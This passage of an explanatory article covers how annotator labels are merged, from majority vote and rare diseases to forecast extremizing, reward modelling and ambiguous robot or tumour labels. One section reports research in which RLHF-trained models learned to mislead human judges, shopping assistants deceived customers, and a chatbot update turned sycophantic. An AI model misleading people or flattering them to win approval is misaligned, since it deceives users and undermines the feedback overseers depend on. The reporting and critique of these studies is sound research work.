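healthy scan: 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

The vote therefore finds 70 of the 200 diseased scans and wrongly flags 71 healthy ones, for a sensitivity of 35% and a precision of 50%. Acting on any single flag gives

diseased scan: 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784

healthy scan: 1 − 0.95³ = 0.143

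This rule finds 157 diseased scans and wrongly flags 1,398 healthy ones. Sensitivity rises to 78%, and precision falls to 10%. The table below groups the scans by how many annotators flagged them.

| Flags | Diseased scans | Healthy scans | Chance of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 8,402 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 86 | 1,327 | 6% |
| 2 | 58 | 70 | 45% |
| 3 | 13 | 1 | 91% |

The majority vote misses all 86 diseased scans with exactly one flag, and these outnumber the diseased scans with two or three. Its overall accuracy is still 98%, the same as if it called every scan healthy.

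Hiring more annotators lowers the vote's sensitivity, to 32% with five and 25% with eleven, because the jury theorem works in reverse when each voter is usually wrong. The vote misses rare cases because the individual annotators usually miss them, and rarity matters only because it helps to lower the annotators' sensitivity. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation*, prove that a large enough majority vote gets every category right, however rare, if annotators are independent and enough of them are good at recognising each category.

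Real annotators tend to miss the same difficult cases, which makes a single flag less useful than the example implies. Suppose each annotator catches 70% of the cases in an easy half and 10% in a hard half, so overall sensitivity is still 40%. Acting on any flag then finds 62% of the diseased scans, down from 78% in the example, and following the majority finds 41%, up from 35%.

### How bad must a miss be?

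Whether to act on one flag depends on what the two mistakes cost. Let *p* be the chance that a scan is diseased, *M* the cost of missing a case and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Leaving the scan alone costs *pM* on average, and flagging it costs (1 − *p*)*F*. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

pM > (1 − p)F, which means p > F / (F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 1/10.

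In the example, a scan with two flags has a 45% chance of disease, so treating it as positive makes sense if a miss is more than 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. Acting on a single flag finds one more case for about every 15 extra false alarms, so it makes sense only if a miss is more than 15 times as bad. Majority vote is therefore the best rule only if a miss is between 1.2 and 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Below 1.2, a team should require all three annotators to agree.

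A false alarm does much more harm if a flag leads straight to surgery than if it leads to another look at the scan. A team can therefore use single flags to choose which scans go to adjudication without treating them as final labels. In the example, reviewers would look at 1,555 scans instead of 10,000, and those scans would include 78% of the cases of disease.

### Why a model seldom names a rare class

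A model can make the same mistake even when every label is correct. At 2% prevalence, there are 49 healthy scans for every diseased one. Disease is the more likely answer only if the scan's features are more than 49 times as common among diseased scans as among healthy ones.

Suppose a faint shadow appears in 90% of diseased scans and 3% of healthy ones. Among the 10,000 scans, 180 diseased and 294 healthy ones have the shadow, so a scan with the shadow has a 38% chance of being diseased, and a well-calibrated model outputs 38%. If the software then picks the likeliest class, it labels all of these scans healthy, even though they include 90% of the diseased scans. A threshold of 10% would flag them all, with no need to retrain the model.

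Majority-vote labels make this worse. In the earlier example, the vote marks only 35% of diseased scans as diseased. If the annotators' mistakes had nothing to do with how a scan looks, a model that could recognise the disease perfectly would learn to give diseased scans a 35% probability of disease and healthy ones 0.7%. Picking the more likely class would then never flag anything. A lower threshold would again fix the problem. But if annotators mostly miss faint signs of disease, the model learns to treat those signs as healthy, and a new threshold can't fully undo that.

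### Eye disease: the vote helped, but not enough

Voting can improve the detection of an uncommon disease when each expert recognises most cases. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* by Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017; published in *Ophthalmology* in 2018), three retinal specialists graded photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes. They first worked alone, then discussed every image they disagreed on until they reached a consensus. The consensus grade was moderate or worse for 210 of the 1,813 gradable images.

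Before the discussion, the specialists' individual sensitivities for those 210 images ranged from 74% to 82%. Their majority vote reached 88.1%, with only ten false alarms. It missed the other 25 images (11.9%), which were found only in adjudication. The majority had graded 22 of them as free of the disease and three as mild. All 25 were moderate cases, so the vote missed no severe ones. Adding the votes of three general ophthalmologists reduced sensitivity to 84.8%.

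The consensus isn't an independent standard, because the same three specialists produced it. They had no reason to discuss an image that all three had graded the same way, so the consensus also missed any case that all three had missed. Compared with the ophthalmologists' majority, the consensus was more severe on 114 images and less severe on 79. The ophthalmologists had often missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels, or mistaken dust and lens marks for disease.

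Krause and colleagues also trained a model that used thresholds to choose a grade instead of picking the most likely one. It first checked whether the probability of the most severe grade exceeded its threshold, then moved down the scale one grade at a time. The researchers set the thresholds for high sensitivity, using a separate set of adjudicated images. The model found 97.1% of the moderate or worse cases, with 123 false alarms, while the ophthalmologists' majority vote found 83.8%, with 31 false alarms.

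*Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024), a later study of the same disease, found many false alarms as well as misses in human labels. It covered 736,083 images from a screening programme in China. A second grader checked every image that the first had marked for referral, but only 15% of the others, and a senior grader, rather than a vote, settled disagreements. Ophthalmologists then reviewed samples of images on which a model disagreed with the final labels. They found that referral was unnecessary for 64% of the images that only the graders had marked for it, and necessary for 5% of those that only the model had marked. Applied to the whole programme, those rates imply about 5,900 false alarms and 3,000 missed cases in the labels.

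That amounts to errors in only 1.2% of the labels, but correcting them raised the model's measured sensitivity from 79.6% to 92.1%. The effect was large because the graders had marked only 6% of images for referral, so a few thousand mistakes made up a substantial share of the positive labels. However, the reviewers looked only at images where the model and the graders disagreed, so every correction favoured the model. Cases that both missed stayed in the data labelled as healthy.

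### Mistakes in medical answers

Factual errors in a chatbot's answer can be as easy to overlook as small lesions, because most of the surrounding text is correct. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, including 140 for which they had requested a deliberate error. Twenty annotators (medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers) judged each section of the answers, usually a paragraph or a list item.

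At least two people judged each of 1,741 sections that made some claim. Each section's annotators all agreed in 77% of cases, but they agreed that there was an error in only six. On another 402, some annotators saw an error and others didn't.

The researchers also asked GPT-5, a language model, to look for errors, then sent 834 sections to adjudication. These included the 402 disputed sections, 389 that only GPT-5 had flagged, and 35 in which everyone had apparently missed a planted error. Medical experts judged every section from their own knowledge, and fact-checkers separately looked for published evidence. The experts found errors in 692 sections and the fact-checkers in 596.

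Measured against these decisions, a single first-round annotator found only about 20% of the errors. Three such annotators working independently would find about 10% by majority vote and 49% if one flag were enough. Single flags were also far more reliable than in the example of the scans. The medical experts judged 87% of the annotators' flags correct, and the fact-checkers judged 75% correct. A majority vote would have discarded many correct flags to remove a few wrong ones.

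Nearly all of the 834 sections came from disagreements among the annotators or between the annotators and GPT-5, so they were not a random sample. The other sections could still contain errors that everyone missed. The figures also depend heavily on the adjudicators, who read comments arguing that a section was wrong. The medical experts found an error in 65% of their judgements before reading the comments and in about 85% afterwards. Some comments supplied facts that the experts lacked, but others may have persuaded them without adding facts.

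Adjudicators often disagreed with one another too. Two fact-checkers judging the same section agreed 67% of the time. Pairs of medical experts agreed on 92 of 114 sections, but both found no error in only two of those. Because the experts called almost everything an error, they would often have agreed by chance. Their agreement scored 0.05 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

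Some of the "missed" errors also reflect a change in the instructions. First-round annotators were told they didn't need to check references, while the medical experts were told to count a nonexistent publication as a minor error. The first-round instructions also said that many, if not most, sections would be accurate, which may have encouraged people to find nothing wrong. But the medical experts called 35% of the sections seriously wrong before reading any comments, so many of the misses were not trivial.

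Cecil and Freedman found a similar pattern in MedExpert, an existing dataset of chatbot answers about pregnancy and mental health. Medical experts reviewed 65 sections that the dataset treated as correct but GPT-5 had flagged, and found errors in 78% of them. Some errors seemed minor, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, a test that takes fluid from the womb. Others could have caused harm, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal after that test.

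Incomplete labels can also make a good detector look useless. When the researchers used only the sections on which all the first-round annotators agreed, 2% of GPT-5's flags counted as correct. After adjudication, the figure was 90%. That second figure is somewhat inflated, because GPT-5 had helped choose what the adjudicators reviewed. In new runs its precision was about 81%, though some of the new flags counted as wrong may have been real errors that nobody had reviewed.

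### Methods built for rare labels

Teams can also change how they merge labels. The Dawid–Skene method already allows an annotator to be better at recognising one category than another, but it treats all items in a category as equally difficult. Singer and colleagues propose a method called CC-Rasch that allows for both differences. If item *i* truly belongs to category *k*, the probability that annotator *r* labels it correctly is

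σ(αᵣₖ − βᵢₖ)

where αᵣₖ is the annotator's ability with that category, βᵢₖ is the item's difficulty, and the function σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If an annotator usually misses the rare category, their "nothing here" counts for little. Like Dawid–Skene, CC-Rasch needs no known answers.

On 16 datasets with two categories, majority vote found an average of 73.2% of the items in the rarer category, Dawid–Skene 81.1% and CC-Rasch 85.9%. PLAT, an older method designed for uneven categories, matched CC-Rasch. Singer and colleagues don't report false alarms directly, but we can estimate them from the other published scores. The table below gives estimates for 1,000 items from a product-classification dataset, of which about 122 belong to the rare category.

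| Method | Rare items found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 75 | 56 | 57% |
| Dawid–Skene | 78 | 17 | 82% |
| CC-Rasch | 100 | 160 | 39% |
| PLAT | 108 | 339 | 24% |

CC-Rasch finds 22 more rare items than Dawid–Skene but raises 143 more false alarms. By the rule above, this is worthwhile if a miss is more than about six times as bad as a false alarm.

The trade-off isn't always so severe. On a set of medical sentences, CC-Rasch raised sensitivity from 72.0% under majority vote to 97.1%, and a combined score that also penalises false alarms improved slightly. The evidence is weakest for datasets with the most uneven categories. On three such datasets with more than two categories, average sensitivity doubled from 18.5% to 37.0%. However, the published figures are consistent with only nine rare items in each dataset, and two of the datasets have nearly identical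 results.

Better methods of merging labels also can't recover a finding that annotators almost never report. On a spam dataset with about 23 labels per item, all six methods found the same 9.7% of the rarer category.

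## When are most annotators wrong?

Annotators overlook rare diseases partly because they seldom see them, but most people can also be wrong about ordinary questions. For example, most say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania because they know it as a large, historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg.

Condorcet's jury theorem works in reverse on such questions, as it did for the scans that most annotators missed. Suppose five independent annotators each have a 40% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The probability that their majority is right is

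10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 0.2304 + 0.0768 + 0.0102 = 0.317

The vote is right 32% of the time, which is less often than any one of the annotators, so the best panel size is one. With 101 annotators, the vote would be right only about 2% of the time.

On a question with two options, annotators who guess at random are right half the time. For them to do worse, many of them must share misleading evidence, such as Philadelphia's fame, which leads people to think it is the capital of Pennsylvania. With more than two options, the most common answer can be right even when most annotators are wrong, as long as their mistakes are spread across the wrong options. If 40% know the answer and the rest split evenly among three wrong ones, the right answer gets 40% of the labels and each wrong answer gets 20%.

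A team that knew which questions mislead people could reverse the vote and be right 68% of the time in the example, but the votes alone don't identify those questions. The team could instead give better annotators more weight. *Regret-weighted Bayes Fusion for Distributed Experimental Design* (2026) shows that majority vote is generally not the best rule when voters differ in reliability. If both answers are equally likely beforehand and annotators err independently, the best weight for someone who is right with probability *p* is ln(p / (1 − p)). The weight is 2.20 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for someone right 60% of the time, so one of the better annotators outweighs five of the others. To use these weights, the team has to know who is reliable, which the Dawid–Skene method infers from how annotators agree with each other. When most annotators share a mistake, the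 method can rate the few who know better as unreliable.

### The "surprisingly popular" answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule that can overturn a mistaken majority without any record of who is reliable. Each person answers the question and also predicts what percentage of the others will say yes. The rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

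People who say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania expect almost everyone to agree with them. Those who say no expect to be in the minority, because they know that the mistake is common. Both groups therefore predict a large share of yes votes. The actual share is smaller, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct. When the question is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, more people say yes than the group predicted, so the rule picks the majority's answer, which is correct.

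Weighting votes by confidence did not correct the answer to the Philadelphia question, because the two sides were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues prove that no method based only on votes and confidence can always find the right answer. Their proof uses simplified versions of the Philadelphia and Columbia questions, with ideal reasoners who know how people would vote if the correct answer were yes or if it were no. For Philadelphia, 95% would vote yes if that were correct and 67% if it were not. For Columbia, the figures are 67% and 17%. The reasoners' starting expectations differ between the two questions, and each reasoner treats their own opinion as evidence. The table below shows the results, with the average predictions calculated from the other figures.

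| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Yes share predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
| Yes share predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidences are identical, so only voters' predictions of the vote can distinguish the two questions. A yes voter on Philadelphia gives "yes" a two-thirds chance of being right, and so predicts that ⅔ × 95% + ⅓ × 67% = 86% of people will vote yes. Every such prediction is a weighted average of the two possible vote shares, so it lies between them. An answer gets more votes when it is correct, so the actual vote for the correct answer is the higher of its two possible shares, and the predictions underestimate it.

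Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, trivia, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Overall, it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. The reduction was 48% for capitals but only 14% for trivia, where respondents mostly predicted nearly even splits, which gave the rule little information. On the questions for which the researchers had also measured confidence, the rule made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote.

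The artworks show how a vote can amplify a sensible assumption. Most art is cheap, so someone who doesn't recognise a piece will reasonably guess a low price. A typical art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority vote of professionals got it right only 10% of the time. Each voter had already allowed for the rarity of expensive art, so the vote counted the same assumption many times. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a "high" verdict from 50% to about 25%.

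These results probably overstate the benefit for an ordinary dataset. The questions about capitals always named the state's most populous city, which is easy to mistake for the capital. The researchers also chose the trivia questions so that the majority would be wrong about half the time. The method's inventors ran all of these tests themselves.

The guarantee also depends on the strong assumptions that respondents answer honestly, have a good idea of how others would vote if either answer were correct, and together hold enough evidence to settle the question. The proof assumes an unlimited number of respondents, though the rule did well with groups of 20 to 50. People who find the prediction too hard and say 50% do little harm, because they only move the result closer to the majority's answer. Someone who wants a particular answer to win can do more harm by dishonestly predicting that few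 people will choose it. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people according to how accurate their predictions are and how surprisingly popular their answers are, which makes honesty the best strategy.

The rule could help with the comment that ten annotators scored for harm, if four of them recognised a coded insult. Suppose those four know the code is obscure and expect 25% of people to call the comment harmful, while the other six expect 5%. The average prediction is 13%, but the actual share is 40%, so the rule selects "harmful" because more annotators chose it than predicted. If the annotators disagreed because of their values, the rule would still select an answer, even though there might be no correct one.

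### Why an average can be too cautious

An average can be wrong even when everyone has reasoned well. Suppose two forecasters both start from a 50% chance that a company will fail. One studies its accounts, the other interviews its customers, and each finds evidence that raises their estimate to 70%. Suppose also that the two pieces of evidence are independent of each other once we know whether the company fails. The average of the estimates is 70%, but someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would put the chance above 70%.

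We can calculate how much more with log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 70% has log-odds of ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.8473. Each forecaster's evidence therefore contributes 0.8473:

0 + 0.8473 + 0.8473 = 1.6946

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.6946)) = 0.845

The combined evidence supports 84.5%. Forecasters call the correction "extremizing". They average the forecasts, usually as log-odds, and multiply the average by a number greater than one to move it away from 50%. Here the right multiplier is 2. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this as a state-of-the-art way to combine forecasts and cites studies in which it improved accuracy.

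Extremizing backfires when the forecasters have the same evidence. If both had read the same accounts, 70% would be the right answer and 84.5% would be overconfident. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) gives an example in which the best combined forecast rises from 2/3 to 4/5 as the overlap in information falls, and the best rule changes gradually from plain averaging to strong extremizing. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that forecasts from close collaborators need little extremizing, while those from very different sources need a lot.

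Annotators usually look at the same item, so adding up their log-odds can produce a far too confident estimate. If ten people each give a 70% chance that a blurred photograph shows a frog, the sum implies 99.98%, even though the same blur makes them all unsure.

A team can also extremize in the wrong direction. Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients, and two doctors with independent evidence each put a patient's chance of having it at 30%. Each has found evidence that raises the log-odds from −2.197 to −0.847, an increase of 1.350. Together they support

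−2.197 + 1.350 + 1.350 = 0.503, or a probability of 62%

Both doctors think the patient is probably healthy, but their combined evidence suggests the patient is probably ill. Doubling the average log-odds would lower the forecast from 30% to 16%, because doubling moves it further from 50%, even though the evidence had raised it from 10%. The formula that Epping and colleagues applied to judgements of blood cells can avoid this mistake because it shifts the estimates as well as stretching them.

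*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* points out that a team needs cases with known outcomes to determine how much to extremize and in which direction. Without them, the team is guessing how much its forecasters' evidence overlaps. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) shows that extremizing doesn't always help, but that when forecasters differ in how much they know, their average is more likely than not to need it under the paper's model.

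### Approval from people who cannot check

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a chatbot's answers, and a reward model learns to predict their judgements. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters can't tell a correct answer from a wrong but convincing one, the training rewards both. Hiring more raters with the same limitation reduces random variation in the scores but doesn't correct this error.

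Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small language models. One answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general chatbot preferences and the other on judgements of the same kind of argument. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people relied on a few simple tests.

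The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the answers about passages, with three minutes for each, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. Judges earned more when they were right. They approved answers more often after RLHF, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The table below includes the share of wrong answers that people accepted, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

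| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgements | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges spent at least as much time on the work after RLHF as before, using the full three minutes on the reading task in both cases and slightly longer on the programs. But the trained models invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that passed the judges' own tests.

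ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* later undermined much of this evidence. It reports that the code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passages. The critics repeated the experiment with general preferences, using full passages, a newer model and written reasoning before each answer, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. They did not repeat the study with human judges or rerun the other two experiments, though they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming prompts.

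*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that many companies also shorten texts to save computing power, and that withholding the passage from the reward model simulates people who have no time to check a long document. Their reply partly justifies withholding the passage from the reward model, but a chatbot that can't see the passage can learn little except how to sound right. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF misleads people, though they do suggest what can happen when neither the chatbot nor the reward model has the facts.

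Sometimes nobody can check an answer at the time, because its value depends on what happens next. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants with feedback from a language model playing the customer. One assistant learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and another from ratings given once the simulated customer knew whether the product met their needs. The researchers then had 200 people shop with one assistant or the other.

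| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Immediate satisfaction was almost the same for the two assistants, so averaging a larger number of immediate ratings would not have revealed the difference. Deception was unusually easy in the experiment because buyers could learn about the products only from the chatbot.

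OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes contributed to the problem along with several other changes. Before the launch, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response, and began to withdraw it three days later.

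### Does expert feedback help?

Annotators do better when they can check the answers they are judging. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared three ways of collecting human preferences for a reward model. When annotators saw only the conversation and two answers, their labels improved the reward model's score by 0.4 points. Adding notes about the task, such as what a good answer should contain, raised the gain to 1.1 points. When annotators could also use search engines and strong language models, the gain was 3.2 points. Some of that gain may come from the language models' output rather than the annotators' own checking.

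Non-experts can now be less useful than the models they are meant to train. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) notes that many reward models already outperform non-expert raters, so only the best annotations can improve them. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowdworkers repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 earlier papers. Language models agreed with the human coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another, while crowdworkers agreed with the coders less. This doesn't prove the crowdworkers were wrong, since the coders could share mistakes too.

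Crowds can also be too generous. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts and crowdworkers judged how well people responded to someone describing a personal problem. In one set of conversations, crowdworkers found strong signs in 50% of cases that the responder had understood the other person's situation, while experts found them in only 20%. A chatbot trained on the crowd's judgements could learn that a fairly superficial reply is enough.

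Non-experts' preferences sometimes agree with accuracy. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated chatbots' medical answers. Laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete, but they trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them more accurate. Both patterns are uncertain because there were so few raters, but a team can't assume lay approval is related to accuracy in the same way for every model.

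Teams use crowds because experts are expensive. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tested whether reward models could learn more from each expert judgement if it came with written comments. The comments helped when the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B. For a stronger model, Haiku 4.5, adding the comments to the prompt generally worked no better than a good prompt without them. The expert was a language model in every experiment, so the results may not carry over to human specialists.

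Convincing mistakes can mislead experts too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians who assess skin conditions answered questions with help from a language model, without knowing that some of its answers were wrong. The help made them more accurate overall but also led them to rely on the model when they shouldn't have.

On some questions, experts are hardly better than junior researchers. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) asked both groups to sort research pitches into four levels of quality. The experts' majority vote was right for 41.6% of the 89 pitches without a tie, compared with 36.1% for same-sized panels of juniors. With so few pitches, that gap could easily be chance. Agreement within each group was barely above chance, at 0.047 for experts and 0.032 for juniors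 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

Mental-health experts also disagreed sharply when they rated chatbot responses in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), most of all on suicide and self-harm. Their reliability was only 0.087 on whether a response kept appropriate boundaries, where 1 would mean that differences between responses explained all the variation in scores. The ratings depended more on each expert's own approach than on the response, and the averaged scores matched no expert's judgement.

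## When is the average of good answers a bad answer?

Averaging labels can produce a bad answer even when every annotator has given a good one. Suppose a hundred people drive towards a tree in an open field. Half steer 20 degrees to the left, half steer 20 degrees to the right, and everyone misses the tree. A model trained on their steering angles with squared error learns to predict the mean, which is 0, so it will drive into the tree.

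Training with absolute error instead would hardly help, because every angle from 20 degrees left to 20 degrees right has the same average error. Adding more drivers wouldn't help either, because the original drivers made no mistakes for averaging to cancel.

### Predicting several peaks

A model can avoid the tree if it predicts how likely each angle is instead of predicting one angle. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, built a neural network that does this by adding several bell curves together. For an input *x* and a possible answer *t*, the predicted probability density is

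p(t | x) = α₁φ₁(t | x) + α₂φ₂(t | x) + … + αₘφₘ(t | x)

Each φ is a bell curve with its own centre and width, and the α values are weights that add up to one. The network calculates the weights, centres and widths from the input, so it can predict two peaks when a tree is ahead and one when the road is empty. Training minimises −ln p(t | x), which is low when the curves assign high density to what people did.

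We can model the drivers with two bell curves centred on 20 degrees left and 20 degrees right, each with a weight of one half and a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The density for a driver who steered 20 degrees left is then 0.0997, and the loss is 2.31. The best single bell curve is centred on 0 degrees, with a standard deviation of about 20 degrees. For the same driver, its density is only 0.0121 and the loss is 4.41, and its most likely steering angle leads into the tree.

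Bishop tested the method on a simulated robot arm with two segments, 0.8 and 0.2 units long. The arm can reach many points in two ways, with its elbow up or down. Averaging the joint angles of the two positions gives a straight arm, which points in the right direction but reaches too far. If the target is 0.9 units from the shoulder, for example, the hand misses by 0.1. Over 1,000 test positions, the root-mean-square error was 0.0578 for a network trained with squared error and 0.0053 for the mixture density network.

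If a user wants one answer, taking the mean of the predicted distribution would still steer the car into the tree. One of Bishop's suggestions is to take the centre of the curve with the largest weight. That answer can change abruptly as the input changes, which is dangerous if a car has already started to turn. Many newer models reduce the danger by predicting a short sequence of actions at once.

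### Demonstrations that differ

Robots often learn by behavioural cloning, in which a model learns to copy what an expert did in each situation. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, tested several such models on a surgical robot that had two valid ways to grasp a piece of tissue. A model trained by regression averaged the two grasps and never succeeded. Another model could have represented both grasps but learned only one, and it succeeded 85% of the time. Missing one of two good answers does little harm if the robot needs only one, though it would matter if an obstacle blocked the learned grasp.

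Many current models generate actions from random noise. A diffusion policy, for example, refines random numbers step by step into an action, so different starting numbers can lead to different actions. Such models can still produce blends. In two simulated navigation tasks with 16 valid routes each, the generative models that Datres and colleagues tested found nearly all the routes, but only 37% to 52% of their attempts succeeded. A model that turns noise into routes smoothly can't jump from one route to another, so some starting numbers lead to an invalid route in between.

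*Diffusion-2BC* (2026) reports that a basic diffusion policy for driving could turn either left or right where demonstrations conflicted, but could be inconsistent on complex city streets when it had no set route. The researchers added a second branch, which predicts a single action by regression, to help the network learn useful features of the scene. They removed it after training, so the car's actions still come from the diffusion policy rather than an average.

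Harmful blending may be less common than the tree suggests. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared generative models with regression on 28 robot benchmarks, using the same network designs for both. Regression did about as well on most of them, and the generative models did better mainly on tasks that required high precision. The researchers also replaced the generative model's sampled action with the mean of 64 samples. The success rate fell only from 97% to 95% at pushing a T-shaped block, from 99% to 97% at kitchen tasks and from 80% to 76% at hanging up a tool. If the samples had been split between two very different actions, averaging them would probably have reduced success much more.

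One possible reason is that most datasets contain only one good answer for each situation. Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* that a robot almost never observes exactly the same scene twice. Each recorded scene therefore comes with a single action, even if the demonstrator might have acted differently.

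They trained diffusion policies on an artificial task with four equally good kinds of answer for every input, using 1,000 recorded actions each time. With one action for each of 1,000 inputs, the policy memorised each input's action and almost never gave the other three kinds of answer. With 100 actions for each of ten inputs, it gave all four about equally often. With 100,000 recorded actions, however, one action per input worked as well as ten or a hundred. A team with a small budget for labels faces a similar choice between labelling more items and collecting more labels for each item. If it collects only one label per item, it may not discover that a question has several good answers.

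### Outlines that nobody drew

When radiologists outline a tumour, they in effect label every pixel of the scan as inside or outside it. Majority voting merges the outlines one pixel at a time. Hamzaoui, Montagne and colleagues (2023) note in *Morphologically-Aware Consensus Computation via Heuristics-based IterATive Optimization (MACCHIatO)* that this can leave isolated pixels and very irregular edges. Majority voting can also change what the scan appears to show. Suppose three radiologists mark a tumour in a strip of six pixels.

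| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | in | in | in | in | in | in |
| Second radiologist | in | in | out | out | out | out |
| Third radiologist | out | out | out | out | in | in |
| Majority | in | in | out | out | in | in |

Each radiologist drew one tumour, but the majority outline shows two.

Giving each pixel a probability doesn't solve the problem. If two of four radiologists mark an area as a tumour and two see nothing there, every pixel in that area gets 50%. The probabilities would be the same if two had marked only the left half and the other two only the right half. *A Hierarchical Probabilistic U-Net for Modeling Multi-Scale Ambiguities* (2019) makes the general point that separate pixel probabilities leave out how the pixels depend on one another.

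*A Probabilistic U-Net for Segmentation of Ambiguous Images* (Kohl, Romera-Paredes and colleagues, 2018) describes a model trained to draw whole outlines. The model represents each variant of an outline by a few numbers (six worked best) and estimates from the scan which variants are likely. It then picks a variant at random and draws the complete outline. Repeating this can produce other outlines. During training, a second network also receives a radiologist's outline and estimates which numbers should produce it. The loss penalises differences between the model's outline and the radiologist's, and differences between the two networks' estimates.

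The researchers needed a score that compares two sets of outlines, so they used

2 × average d(S, Y) − average d(S, S′) − average d(Y, Y′)

Here *S* and *S′* are outlines from the model, *Y* and *Y′* are outlines from the radiologists, and *d* is one minus the overlap between two outlines (their shared area divided by their combined area). Lower scores are better. Suppose half the radiologists mark an area and half mark nothing. A model that always compromises by marking half the area scores 1. A model that always marks the whole area scores 0.5, and a model that marks the whole area half the time and nothing otherwise scores 0.

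On lung scans that four radiologists had each outlined, the model matched the range of their outlines better than four other methods did, whether each method drew 4, 8 or 16 outlines. A doctor could use the model's outlines to decide whether to order another test, or choose one using information that isn't in the scan.

A later model by Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), described in *Disentangling Preference and Ambiguity for Controllable Medical Lesion Segmentation*, separates the ambiguity of the scan from each expert's drawing habits, so users can have it either produce varied outlines or imitate a chosen expert. *Volumetric Directional Diffusion* (2026) samples outlines for 3D scans, where each outline must also form a coherent 3D shape.

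Some uses require a single reference outline. STAPLE, a common method for producing one, resembles the Dawid–Skene method and estimates how reliable each expert is. Hamzaoui and colleagues show that its result depends on how much empty background the image includes. Experts rarely mark the background by mistake, so a larger background makes their marks seem more reliable. As the background grows, the version that gives each pixel a definite label eventually produces an outline that includes every pixel any expert marked.

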